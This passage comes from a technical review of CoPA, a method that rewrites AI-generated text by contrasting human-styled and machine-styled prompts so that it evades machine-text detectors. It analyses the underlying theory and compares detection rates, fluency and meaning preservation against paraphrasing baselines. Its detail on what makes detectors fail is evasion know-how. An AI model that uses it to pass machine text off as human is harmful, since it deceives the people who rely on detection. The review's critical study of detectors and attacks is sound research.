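This version reduced toxicity but made the text less fluent. Liu and colleagues generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and measured how often at least one was toxic. The rate was 52% for GPT-2 alone, 19% with only an anti-expert and 13% with both additional models. Perplexity, their measure of fluency, rose from 25 for GPT-2 to 52 with only an anti-expert, compared with 32 for the full method. They suggest that contrasting the main model with the anti-expert was less effective than contrasting two models trained on the same kind of comments.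 Higher perplexity was an unwanted side effect in that study, but it may help a method meant to evade statistical detectors.

Li and colleagues contrasted a large model with a small one, without specially training either. Small models produce more repetitive and less coherent text than large ones, so subtracting a small model's next-word scores from a large model's should remove some of the large model's worst faults. Human judges found the resulting text more coherent than text from ordinary sampling.

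O'Brien and Lewis applied the idea to reasoning and wrote it with coefficients of 1 + λ and −λ. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 65-billion-parameter model answered 51.0% correctly on its own, 57.7% when contrasted with a small model at a strength of 0.25, and 44.6% at a strength of 1. They also found that the contrast made the model copy less of the question into its answers.

In a side experiment closer to CoPA, O'Brien and Lewis replaced the small model with the large model itself, given a misleading prompt that contained examples of wrong answers. This raised the score only to 52.0%, compared with 56.8% for a small model at the same contrast strength. The misleading prompt had not made the large model much worse at mathematics, and they suggested that a more damaging prompt might provide a better contrast. Fang and colleagues' search for the most machine-like prompt follows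 the same logic.

### The same formula in classifier-free guidance

A separate line of work began with image generators. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) trained a model to produce images with and without a description, then combined its two predictions to trade variety for quality. Users later replaced the missing description with a negative prompt, which names what the picture should not contain. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) gives "bad quality, deformed" as a typical example.

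Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried the technique over to text. A language model needs no special training for this, because it can already continue a text with or without a given prompt. With a wanted prompt, a negative prompt and a guidance weight γ, their formula is

log p(v) = log p_neg(v) + γ [log p_want(v) − log p_neg(v)],

up to a constant. Collecting the terms gives

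log p(v) = γ log p_want(v) − (γ − 1) log p_neg(v).

This is the same as CoPA's formula when γ is 1 + λ, the wanted prompt is the human-styled one and the negative prompt is the machine-styled one. A weight of γ = 1 means no guidance, and CoPA's λ of 0.5 corresponds to γ = 1.5.

Sanchez and colleagues also tested negative prompts in a chatbot. The negative prompt was the chatbot's default instruction, and the wanted prompt was an edited version that asked, for example, for a sad response. People compared answers with and without guidance in a blind test. At γ = 3, which corresponds to λ = 2, they judged the guided answer better at following the edited instruction in 75% of comparisons. Answers became less relevant to the user's question only at weights of 4 and above.

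In a separate test on a base model, Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance made the next-token distribution more concentrated. Its average entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible tokens, fell from 5.4 to 4.7. Similarly, the leading word in the three-word example rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Guidance may still make text less predictable to a detector, despite concentrating the distribution, because the detector's scoring model isn't given either prompt. It may assign a low probability to a word that is likely in a casual rewrite, as in the capybara problem. The effect also depends on the negative prompt. Sanchez and colleagues contrasted a prompt with no prompt at all, whereas a copying prompt can spread probability over alternatives to the original word, as in the "Newbury" example.

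A few months before CoPA, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had already combined guidance with Li and colleagues' cut-off, set at 0.1, to make models follow developers' standing instructions. The combination helped an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B on all their benchmarks, but did little for a version they had trained to follow such instructions. They infer that guidance may amplify tendencies a model already has. If that holds for CoPA, the contrast can strengthen the human-styled prompt's effect but cannot supply knowledge of human writing that the model lacks.

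Other researchers have applied the formula to style. *SynDec* (2025) contrasts a model's predictions with and without a style prompt, partly to reduce the model's built-in stylistic bias. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) contrast a custom instruction with the default instruction to be a helpful assistant. In one test, they asked models to write like people of various ages, from six to 25. With the instruction alone, Qwen2.5-14B missed the target reading level by an average of 3.4 school grades. With a strong contrast (λ = 2 in CoPA's terms), the gap fell to 1.8 grades. Strongly contrasted texts also had simpler words and shorter sentences.

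This is good evidence that contrasting two prompts can move a model further from its assistant style than a prompt alone. But when Dong and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to play a student who was good at mathematics, the same strong contrast lowered its accuracy from 83.5% to 65.5%.

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey, groups all such methods into one family, defined by a weighted difference between two sets of logits. The family includes an earlier method that contrasts opposite prompts to make models safer. CoPA's contribution is therefore to apply this arithmetic to paraphrase attacks and choose prompts for that purpose.

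### Computation and access

CoPA runs the model twice for every token, and Dong and colleagues estimate that their version needs about twice the computation of ordinary generation. Both passes use the same parameters, so only one copy of the model has to be in memory. Contrasting with a small model adds much less computation, which O'Brien and Lewis put at 3.25% for a model of 65 billion parameters and one of 1.5 billion. Fang and colleagues say that the delay may make CoPA impractical for real-time use, but it matters little to someone rewriting an essay.

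Access to logits is a stricter requirement. The method needs a value under both prompts for every token that survives the cut-off, but many hosted models return only text or the probabilities of a few top tokens. In 2021, OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 gave Liu and colleagues the 100 most likely tokens at each step. That was enough because they ran the expert and anti-expert on their own machines and needed GPT-3 only for the starting probabilities.

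CoPA needs both distributions from the same model. If that model lists probabilities for only some words, a word could be on the list for the human-styled prompt but missing from the list for the machine-styled one, which would leave the ratio of its two probabilities unknown. These are often the words that the contrast raises most. For this reason, Dong and colleagues tested only models with openly released parameters. The four models that Fang and colleagues used for rewriting also had openly released parameters.

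CoPA needs logits only from the model that does the rewriting. Fang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to rewrite text from GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 without access to those models' logits. A company that withholds logits can therefore stop people from running CoPA on its own model, but not from rewriting that model's output with an open model.

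## Does subtracting machine style bring the text closer to human writing?

Fang and colleagues argue that CoPA's contrast between prompts not only lowers detector scores but also brings the model's next-token distribution closer to the words people would choose. Their supporting theorem is correct, but it depends on a condition that nobody can check without knowing how people would have written the text.

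### The theorem and its condition

Let h(v) be the probability that a person would write token v next, p(v) its probability under the human-styled prompt and m(v) its probability under the machine-styled one. Fang and colleagues measure closeness with the KL divergence, which shows how badly one distribution stands in for another:

KL(h‖p) = Σ h(v) log [h(v) / p(v)].

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when people often choose words that the model considers unlikely. The theorem concerns the function

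g(λ) = KL(h‖(1 + λ)p − λm),

which gives the divergence at each contrast strength. Fang and colleagues prove that g is convex, which means that its graph is shaped like a bowl, and that it has a single lowest point unless it is flat. If the graph slopes downwards at λ = 0, the lowest point lies at some positive λ. Every contrast strength up to that point then matches human word choice better than the human-styled prompt alone.

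Everything therefore depends on the slope at zero. Differentiating g gives

g′(0) = Σ h(v) m(v) / p(v) − 1,

so the condition for the theorem is

Σ h(v) m(v) / p(v) < 1.

The sum is the average of m/p over the words people write. This ratio is below 1 for words that are more likely under the human-styled prompt and above 1 for words that are more likely under the machine-styled one.

If people chose words exactly as the model does under the human-styled prompt, h would equal p, the sum would reduce to the total of m, which is 1, and the slope would be zero. The contrast helps only if people's word choices lean away from the machine-styled prompt even more than the model's do under the human-styled one. The human-styled prompt therefore has to move the model toward human writing without moving it all the way. If it goes too far, for instance by making a news report chattier than a journalist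 would, the contrast makes the match worse.

### Logits instead of probabilities

Fang and colleagues prove the theorem for a mixture of probabilities, but in practice they contrast logits, which gives different results. In the earlier example with "began", "embarked" and "started", contrasting logits at λ = 0.5 gave probabilities of 0.62, 0.15 and 0.22, while mixing the probabilities gives 0.65, 0.10 and 0.25. At λ = 0.75, the mixture gives "embarked" a probability of zero, and any stronger contrast makes it negative. Contrasting logits avoids this because the softmax always returns positive numbers.

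A similar theorem does hold for logits. With the combined distribution that CoPA uses, the divergence from h is

G(λ) = KL(h‖p) − λ Σ h(v) log [p(v) / m(v)] + log Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the total that makes the combined probabilities add up to 1. The first term is constant and the second is a straight line. The third is convex because its second derivative is a variance, which is never negative. G is therefore convex too, and it slopes downwards at zero when

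KL(h‖m) > KL(h‖p) + KL(p‖m).

Ordinary distances cannot satisfy this condition, because a direct route is never longer than a detour. But KL divergence behaves more like a squared distance. In a triangle, the square of one side exceeds the sum of the squares of the other two when the angle between those two is greater than 90 degrees. The condition therefore means, roughly, that p lies between m and h.

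The two conditions usually agree, but not always. Suppose people wrote "started" 64% of the time, "embarked" 26% and "began" 10%. The sum in the original theorem would be 0.97, so a weak enough mixture of probabilities would bring the model slightly closer to human word choice. But the logit condition would fail, so any contrast of the kind CoPA uses would move the model further away.

Both versions describe a single word. For a whole text, the divergence is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the texts people would write. A sum of convex functions is convex, so one contrast strength can be best overall while making some steps worse. CoPA's cut-off complicates this slightly, because the divergence is infinite if people ever use a word the method has ruled out.

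### Two possible human writers

The same three words show how much depends on h. Their probabilities are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 under the human-styled prompt and 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 under the machine-styled one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one group of people rarely writes "embarked" while another uses it half the time, as people might in a report on an expedition.

| | People avoid "embarked" | People favour "embarked" |
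|---|---|---|
| h for "began", "embarked", "started" | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| Sum in the original theorem (must be below 1) | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| KL(h‖m) | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| KL(h‖p) + KL(p‖m) (must be smaller than the row above) | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Divergence with the human-styled prompt alone | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Divergence with the contrast at λ = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

The contrast removes most of the mismatch for the first group but more than triples it for the second, even though the two prompts and the arithmetic are the same. In the second group, the human-styled distribution is still slightly closer to h than the machine-styled one is (0.10 against 0.11). A prompt can therefore improve on machine style even when contrasting the two increases the mismatch.

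Even when the condition holds, too strong a contrast moves the text further from human writing. The slope of G at any λ is the average of log(p/m) over the words CoPA would choose, minus its average over the words people choose. The best λ makes these averages equal, so CoPA's text leans toward human-styled words as much as human text does. For the first group, the human average is 0.67. CoPA's average is 0.34 with no contrast, 0.59 at λ = 0.5 and 0.74 at λ = 1. The two averages match at about λ = 0.73. At λ = 2, the divergence is 0.16, higher than the 0.12 with no contrast.

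### Is the condition likely to hold?

Fang and colleagues argue that the condition holds but do not measure whether it does. They reason that p should lie somewhere between m and h, because p comes from a language model and so cannot be far from m, while the human-styled prompt moves it towards h. They illustrate this with a triangle that represents all possible distributions over three words, and advise other researchers to check the assumption in their own setting.

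This argument is plausible for words like "embarked", which models overuse in almost any setting. It is weaker for register, because the human-styled prompt asks for a casual tone and two of the three test collections are news articles and Wikipedia passages. If h describes the people who write such texts, p may already be more casual than h in many places, and the contrast would make it even more casual. If h describes people rewriting an article for a friend, the condition is easier to satisfy, but Fang and colleagues did not set the detectors' thresholds against that kind of human text.

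In *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe a related weakness in methods that contrast a large model with a small one. They prove that the contrast extends a straight line through the two models' logits to an imaginary larger model. This works if logits change in a straight line as models grow. When the small model already gives the obvious answer a high probability, the line can overshoot. In their example, the clues in a question point to "bees", and both models give that answer a high probability, but only the large model also gives weight to "invertebrates". The contrast then ranks "invertebrates" first, although many invertebrates do not fit the clues.

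CoPA draws a similar line from the machine-styled logits through the human-styled ones, and at λ = 0.5 extends it by half its length. Chang and colleagues could use models of intermediate size to check whether the trend was straight, and could fit a curve instead of a line. But CoPA has only two points, and human writing may not lie further along the line through them.

A person retelling the story in the earlier example would almost certainly keep the name "Newbury", but the contrast lowers its probability from 95% to 72%. If people always wrote "Newbury" at that point, the divergence would rise from 0.05 to 0.32. The machine-styled prompt predicts this word correctly, so subtracting its prediction moves the model away from human writing.

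The contrast also cannot remove a habit that is equally strong under both prompts. *EpiCoDe* (2025) uses the same formula to contrast a stronger model with a weaker one, and its analysis shows that the error in the final logit is (1 + λ) times the stronger model's error minus λ times the weaker model's. In CoPA, the two prompts take the place of the two models, so if a word's logit is too high by e under both prompts, the combined error is (1 + λ)e − λe = e. At λ = 0.5, an error would cancel completely if it were three times as large under the machine-styled prompt as under the human-styled one, while unrelated errors would tend to add up.

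CoPA's subtraction can reduce only habits that become stronger under the machine-styled prompt. It leaves in place any bias that is the same under every prompt. This fits poorly with Fang and colleagues' case for CoPA, which is that prompting alone is not enough because a model's statistical bias affects its word choices whatever the prompt.

### Measuring what people would write

Psychologists can estimate h for short sentences by giving people the start of a sentence, asking for the next word and counting the answers. The share of people who give a word is its cloze probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares cloze data for 3,085 sentence openings, each with at least 100 answers, with the predictions of the Pythia family of base models.

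People most often completed "He hated bees and feared encountering a" with "hive". The next most common answers were "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The best-fitting Pythia model, with 2.8 billion parameters, ranked "swarm" and "bee" highest. Across all openings, its probabilities correlated at about 0.49 with the human ones. It particularly underrated words that most people agreed on. When three out of four people gave the same word, the model assigned it a probability of only about 0.25.

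Pythia is far smaller and older than today's assistants, and post-training changes a model's probabilities, so these figures do not carry over to CoPA's rewriting models. But they show that a model can make sensible guesses and still spread its probability across words differently than people do. They also suggest caution about lowering the probability of obvious words, which the contrast with a copying prompt often does.

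Measuring h for a real rewrite would take a lot of work. At 100 answers per position, a 300-word text would need 30,000 answers, and each person would first have to read the original story and the unfinished rewrite. Even then, 100 answers are too few to measure shares below 1%, so we would learn little about rare words, where the contrast can have its largest effects.

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, argue that avoiding a general "machine" signal is an ill-posed goal because every writer has particular habits. A text could use each word at the average human rate and still combine habits that no single person has. This objection applies to the theorem even if its condition holds, because the theorem's h is a single distribution for all human writing.

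### Perplexity

Fang and colleagues could not measure the divergence from h, but they measured some properties of the finished texts, including perplexity, which they calculated with the language model GPT-Neo.

| Perplexity | News articles | Wikipedia passages | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine text | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.79 |
| DIPPER rewrite | 14.76 | 14.70 | 11.61 |
| CoPA rewrite | 15.58 | 17.77 | 13.08 |
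| Human text | 16.11 | 19.52 | 27.54 |

Fang and colleagues treat lower perplexity as better and point out that CoPA's texts score below human writing. This is reasonable if perplexity measures quality, but text that resembles human writing should have about the same perplexity as human writing. By this standard, CoPA does well on news, where it closes 93% of the gap between machine and human text, and fairly well on Wikipedia passages, where it closes 81%. It closes only 27% of the gap on long answers.

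The last result is surprising because the human answers come from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations, and a prompt for casual writing should suit those better than it suits news. The model's casual writing may be much tidier than what people post online, but the figures do not show this.

Similar perplexity is also weak evidence of similar writing, because perplexity is an average. A text has a perplexity of 16 if every token has a probability of 1 in 16, but also if half the tokens have a probability of 1 in 2 and the other half 1 in 128. The DIPPER rewrites of news articles, for example, had a perplexity close to the human figure, but Fast-DetectGPT still flagged 76% of them at a 5% false-positive rate.

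### Vocabulary

Fang and colleagues also report that CoPA's texts have a more varied vocabulary than the originals. They measure this in two ways on the news articles. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. MTLD is the average number of words it takes for that ratio to fall below a set level, usually 0.72. Higher values on both measures mean less repetition.

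| News articles | Type-token ratio | MTLD |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine text | 0.57 | 111 |
| DIPPER rewrite | 0.55 | 75 |
| CoPA rewrite | 0.67 | 146 |

A measure of variety in sentence structure also rose, from 0.47 in the originals to 0.56 in CoPA's rewrites. Fang and colleagues present these increases as signs of quality, but they give no figures for the human articles, so the increases don't show whether CoPA's texts became more or less like human writing. Part of the increase in type-token ratio could also come from shorter rewrites, because longer texts repeat more words.

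*Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis, 2025) compared essays that 240 people and four ChatGPT models wrote on the same question. The models' essays had greater lexical diversity on all six measures, and the two newest models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most from people. The human essays did not differ significantly by education or by whether English was the writer's first language. For essays like these, increasing lexical diversity further would make machine text less like human writing.

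Studies of news have found the opposite. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2023), human articles had the highest MTLD, a measure of lexical diversity, followed by text from LLaMA, Mistral and Falcon models. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) reports that human writers used about twice as many different vocabulary items as any single model, although text pooled from all the models was more varied than the human text. Whether human or AI text is more varied therefore depends on the genre, the models and the measure.

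Dubois and colleagues report the kind of human MTLD figures that are missing for CoPA, though for a different mix of texts. Their human samples averaged 95, and their Llama samples averaged 121 at the standard temperature. If the human news articles in Fang and colleagues' test were similar to Dubois's human samples, the original machine texts, at 111, were already more varied than the human articles, and CoPA's texts, at 146, were even further from them. MTLD varies with genre and with how researchers split text into words, so this comparison is tentative without the missing human figures.

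### Fluency

For the human evaluation, Fang and colleagues recruited ten native English speakers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and used 100 pairs of texts from each collection. The raters scored natural fluency from 1 to 5.

| Average fluency, human raters | News articles | Wikipedia passages | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine text | 4.94 | 4.81 | 4.99 |
| CoPA rewrite | 4.74 | 4.56 | 4.53 |
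| DIPPER rewrite | 4.25 | 4.02 | 4.04 |
| Human text | 4.40 | 3.98 | 3.75 |

CoPA's texts scored higher than human writing in every collection, so the rewriting did not make them clumsy. But the plain machine text scored highest, so a high rating cannot be a sign of human authorship. The instructions defined the top score as text that flows naturally, with idiomatic phrasing and no awkwardness, and raters were not asked whether a person seemed to have written it.

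CoPA closed 37% of the gap to the human scores on news and long answers, and 30% on Wikipedia passages. DIPPER came closer than CoPA to the human score in all three collections. That does not make its writing more human, because a person and a paraphrasing model can lose marks for different faults, such as a rambling sentence from a person or a poorly chosen word from DIPPER.

GPT-4 also rated the texts. On news, it gave CoPA's output 4.64, the original machine text 4.33 and the human articles 3.88, so by that measure CoPA moved the text further from human writing. On the other two collections, CoPA's output scored slightly below the machine text but about a point above the human text. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine the human raters' linguistic backgrounds in detail and that a fuller human study is needed.

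### Passing a detector and resembling a person

Fang and colleagues treat CoPA's low detection rates as confirmation that the theorem's condition holds in practice. They also note that detection by Fast-DetectGPT was lowest at an intermediate contrast strength, roughly as the theory predicts. But a detector's score doesn't measure divergence from h. Detection can fall because a text has moved closer to human writing or because it has moved away from machine writing in some other direction.

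The high-temperature text that Dubois and colleagues produced was a case of the second kind. A mild penalty for repeating tokens had a similar effect in their study. The AUROC of Binoculars fell to 0.07, while the texts' MTLD rose to 428, more than four times the human level. Across all 37 sampling settings, the detectors did worst on text whose next words were hardest to predict. The correlation between average entropy and AUROC was −0.91 for Binoculars and −0.94 for Fast-DetectGPT. A rewriting method can therefore lower these scores by making text less predictable, whether or not people would write that way.

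If a detector's threshold flags 5% of human texts, it should also flag about 5% of AI texts that are indistinguishable from them. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 17% of CoPA's news rewrites at that threshold, so it could still distinguish some of them from human writing. Raidar, which counts the edits a language model makes to a text, flagged none, probably because a casual rewrite gives the model more to change than an ordinary news article does. A rate below 5% can be chance in a small sample, but it can also mean that the texts are beyond the human level on whatever the detector measures.

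A text can also evade one kind of detector while keeping a machine style that another kind can detect. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested this with StyleDetect, which compares the style of a text with 100 examples from a known model. The comparison uses a neural network trained to recognise when two texts have the same author, regardless of topic. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased machine-written Reddit comments, the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.71 to 0.59, while that of StyleDetect went from 0.98 to 0.99. StyleDetect's AUROC was still 0.98 when they asked the model to imitate a particular author's samples.

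StyleDetect had an advantage because it had seen text from the original models. But a detector that had the same examples and compared meaning instead of style reached only 0.75 on the paraphrases, so the examples alone do not explain StyleDetect's result. Rivera Soto and colleagues did not test CoPA, and its contrast may remove more of the machine style than an ordinary paraphrase does. However, their results show that a fall in Fast-DetectGPT's score is not enough to establish that it does.

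Commercial detectors can also miss ways that AI text differs from human writing, as they did with most base-model texts. Anand and colleagues warn that lower detectability shows only that a text has fewer of the regularities a detector picks up.

Experienced readers may recognise AI text that detectors miss. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* turned the clues its expert annotators used into instructions telling OpenAI's o1-Pro model what to avoid. Many automatic detectors were considerably less accurate on the resulting articles, but the experts as a group still recognised them. Fang and colleagues asked their raters how well CoPA's texts flow. Asking experienced readers whether a human or an AI wrote the texts would test their resemblance to human writing more directly.

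## How does the method compare with ordinary paraphrasing?

Fang and colleagues compared CoPA with two simpler ways of rewording machine text, a paraphrasing model called DIPPER and a plain request to a general-purpose model to rephrase the text in a human style. In their main experiment, eight detectors flagged an average of 60% of the unaltered texts, 48% after the plain request, 41% after DIPPER and 10% after CoPA.

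### The two baselines

*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, because most earlier ones had learned to reword only one sentence at a time. The training data came from novels translated into English more than once, since two translations of the same paragraph have the same meaning but different wording. The researchers prepared 6.3 million pairs of matching passages, shuffled the sentences in one passage of each pair, and trained an 11-billion-parameter language model to produce the other passage from the shuffled one.

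Each pair had two labels, which recorded how much the vocabulary and the order differed. DIPPER users set the same two values, each from 0 to 100. Fang and colleagues set both to 60, the strongest combination in Krishna and colleagues' main tests.

In 2023, paraphrasing with DIPPER defeated several detectors. At a 1% false-positive rate, DetectGPT's detection rate on text from GPT-2 fell from 70% to 5%, and GPTZero's fell from 14% to 1%. The effect on OpenAI's text classifier varied more. Its detection rate on text from GPT-3.5 fell from 30% to 16% for continuations of Wikipedia passages, but only from 40.5% to 38.1% for long answers. DIPPER is still a standard test. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses it at the same settings to produce difficult examples for a new detector, and Xu and colleagues use both DIPPER and a plain paraphrasing request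 as baselines.

Fang and colleagues took their plain request from the paper by Mao and colleagues that introduced the Raidar detector, so their results tables use "Raidar" for both the detector and this way of rewriting. They gave the request to Qwen2.5-72B, the same model they used for CoPA, so any difference between the two methods must come from CoPA's more elaborate prompts, its contrast, or both.

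### The main experiment

GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the original texts. The researchers tested 150 from each of three collections: news articles (XSum), Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), and 250- to 350-word answers to "how" and "why" questions (LongQA).

Five of the eight detectors are familiar: LogRank, DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT, Raidar and OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier. DNA-GPT cuts a text short, has a language model write a new ending and checks how many word sequences the new and original endings share. TOCSIN adds a second test to an existing statistical detector, which deletes random tokens and measures how much the meaning changes. R-Detect is trained to test whether a text is statistically closer to human or machine writing.

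The table gives the average detection rate across all eight, with each threshold set to flag 5% of human texts.

| Average detection rate | News articles | Wikipedia passages | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered machine text | 66.05% | 56.27% | 57.09% |
| DIPPER | 43.14% | 39.38% | 40.27% |
| Plain request | 49.90% | 48.44% | 46.82% |
| CoPA | 12.63% | 11.06% | 7.44% |

Fang and colleagues summarise these results as an average improvement over DIPPER of 30.55% across all the detectors and 57.72% against Fast-DetectGPT. Both figures are percentage points. Across the three collections, the average detection rate was 40.93% after DIPPER and 10.38% after CoPA. For Fast-DetectGPT alone, it was 76.33% and 18.61%. In both cases, the detectors flagged about three-quarters fewer of CoPA's rewrites than of DIPPER's. The difference between CoPA and the plain request was larger, at 38 points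 on average.

### Behind the averages

The results for individual detectors vary widely. These are the figures for news articles, rounded to whole numbers:

| Detector | Unaltered | DIPPER | Plain request | CoPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOCSIN | 98% | 75% | 91% | 27% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 95% | 76% | 85% | 17% |
| DNA-GPT | 80% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| R-Detect | 70% | 48% | 69% | 5% |
| RoBERTa | 67% | 87% | 55% | 23% |
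| LogRank | 63% | 16% | 49% | 5% |
| Raidar | 29% | 14% | 16% | 0% |
| DetectGPT | 27% | 3% | 12% | 4% |

CoPA's advantage is clearest against TOCSIN and Fast-DetectGPT, which flagged at least 86% of the unaltered texts in every collection. They still flagged 67–78% after DIPPER and 73–91% after the plain request, but only 11–28% after CoPA. With 150 texts, a detection rate of 17% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so chance cannot explain gaps this large.

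CoPA had little or no advantage against some other detectors. DNA-GPT checks for repeated word sequences, which almost any rewording breaks up. On news articles, the plain request did nearly as well as CoPA against it. DIPPER did slightly better than CoPA against DetectGPT on news, a difference equivalent to two texts in 150. CoPA had the lowest detection rate in 21 of the 24 combinations of detector and collection, and tied with DIPPER in two.

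The averages also include some weak detectors. DetectGPT and Raidar flagged only 13–36% of the unaltered texts, and DNA-GPT flagged 11% of the long answers. Random flagging would catch 5% at this threshold, so no rewriting method could lower these rates much. Including these detectors makes the average difference between CoPA and DIPPER smaller than the difference against the best detectors.

DIPPER made texts easier for the RoBERTa classifier to detect in all three collections. The detection rate rose from 67% to 87% on news articles, from 41% to 67% on Wikipedia passages and from 39% to 65% on long answers.

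### A stricter threshold

Fang and colleagues chose a 5% false-positive rate for their main results because it shows the differences between methods more clearly, but they also report results at 1%. At 1%, the detectors flagged an average of 39% of the texts before any rewriting, 30% after the plain request, 26% after DIPPER and 4% after CoPA. The order was the same in every collection.

TOCSIN was the most effective detector against CoPA at 1%, flagging 18% of its news rewrites, 13% of its Wikipedia rewrites and 9% of its long answers. Several other detectors caught few texts even before rewriting. DetectGPT and Raidar flagged less than 8% of the unaltered texts in each collection, and DNA-GPT flagged no Wikipedia passages or long answers at all. CoPA's 4% average is therefore partly due to detectors that would have missed most of the texts anyway.

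### Text from other models

Fang and colleagues repeated the test on news articles written by four other models, again at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Average detection rate | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered machine text | 37.40% | 36.96% | 29.81% | 25.17% |
| DIPPER | 38.19% | 29.02% | 33.08% | 30.94% |
| Plain request | 44.77% | 36.07% | 33.29% | 31.19% |
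| CoPA | 11.88% | 3.67% | 8.54% | 5.58% |

Ordinary paraphrasing can make AI text easier to detect. Both baselines raised the average detection rate for text from GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini, and DIPPER clearly reduced it only for Claude's text. All these models are now several generations old.

Paraphrasing probably increases detection of GPT-4o's text more than the table suggests. Raidar flagged 100% of GPT-4o's unaltered texts, an odd result given that it flagged no more than 37% of those from any other model. Across the other seven detectors, the average rises from 20% for unaltered text to 36% after DIPPER and 37% after the plain request.

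DIPPER backfires, possibly because detectors pick up its own writing. The RoBERTa classifier's detection rate on unaltered text ranged from 3% for GPT-4o to 67% for GPT-3.5's news articles. After DIPPER paraphrased the text, the rate was between 65% and 87% whichever model had written the original, so the classifier seems to detect DIPPER's writing rather than what remains of the source model's. OpenAI trained the classifier on GPT-2 text, which may have more in common with DIPPER's output than with GPT-4o's.

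Shill and Nandi also conclude that DIPPER leaves its own signature on a text. In their 2026 tests, it raised AUROC for five of nine detectors. But it lowered the detection rate at 1% false positives for all nine, so it can still help a text pass a strict threshold.

A plain request can also add a new machine style to the text. After Qwen reworded GPT-4o's articles, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate rose from 12% to 46%, and TOCSIN's rose from 24% to 65%. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of detectors, reports a similar effect with a much smaller Qwen model. The model rewrote 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections, with instructions to use an informal tone and vary sentence length. After this light rewriting, every detector's AUROC was at least as high as before. The paper's explanation is that the small model added its own patterns to those already in the text.

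CoPA also rewrites with Qwen, but its output did not have this problem. On GPT-4o's articles, it lowered Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate from 12% to 6% and TOCSIN's from 24% to 10%, but raised the RoBERTa classifier's from 3% to 17%.

### Keeping the meaning

Fang and colleagues used a model called P-SP to check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. P-SP represents each text as a list of numbers by averaging the lists for its word pieces, and the closer two texts' lists are, the higher their similarity score. Krishna and colleagues found that two human translations of the same paragraph scored 0.76 on average, and random pairs of paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09. They therefore treated a paraphrase as keeping the meaning if it scored above 0.76, and Fang and colleagues used the same cut-off.

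Fang and colleagues describe their results as similarity scores, but the figures appear to be the percentage of texts above the cut-off, since each one corresponds to a whole number of texts out of 150. The table also includes human ratings of consistency with the original, on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters did not assess the plain request.

| | News articles | Wikipedia passages | Long answers |
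|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request: share above 0.76 | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| CoPA: share above 0.76 | 94% | 89% | 95% |
| DIPPER: share above 0.76 | 87% | 75% | 95% |
| CoPA: human rating | 4.87 | 4.79 | 4.81 |
| DIPPER: human rating | 4.26 | 4.05 | 4.23 |

The plain request kept the meaning best, probably because it changed the text least, which would also help explain why it did so little against the stronger detectors. CoPA had slightly lower similarity but a much lower detection rate. It did better than DIPPER on both measures, except that the two were almost equal on P-SP for long answers. The raters still saw a clear difference between them on those answers, which a simple pass mark can hide.

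Two examples from Fang and colleagues show the kinds of changes each method makes. GPT-3.5 had written that a South Korean rocket lifted off at 16:00. DIPPER changed this to "1600 a.m.", while CoPA wrote "4 PM". In a story about robbers disguised as police, DIPPER set the crime on the eve of a holiday that does not appear in the printed part of the original. CoPA kept the main facts but made the language more informal, describing criminals "dressed as cops" who had "busted through a fence". Fast-DetectGPT gave DIPPER's versions a machine likelihood of 0.89 and 0.98, and CoPA's 0.04 and 0.15.

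An error like "1600 a.m." in a long passage would probably have little effect on the P-SP score, because one wrong detail barely changes an average. Averaging also ignores word order, so "the council sued the builder" and "the builder sued the council" would get the same list of numbers. The human ratings are therefore better evidence that CoPA's rewrites are faithful, although an average rating can also hide an occasional serious mistake.

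Fang and colleagues also compared CoPA with an attack that uses a surrogate detector to search for effective prompts. On news articles, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 30% of that method's rewrites and TOCSIN flagged 39%, compared with 17% and 27% for CoPA. CoPA's advantage in evading detection was much smaller here than its advantage over DIPPER. The surrogate-based method kept the meaning in 78% of texts, and CoPA did so in 94%.

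### Other rewriting models

CoPA's results depend heavily on which model does the rewriting. Fang and colleagues tried three alternatives to Qwen2.5-72B on the same GPT-3.5 texts. The table gives the results for news articles at a 5% false-positive rate, with DIPPER for comparison.

| Method and rewriting model | Fast-DetectGPT | TOCSIN |
|---|---|---|
| CoPA with QwQ-32B | 11% | 10% |
| CoPA with Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 27% |
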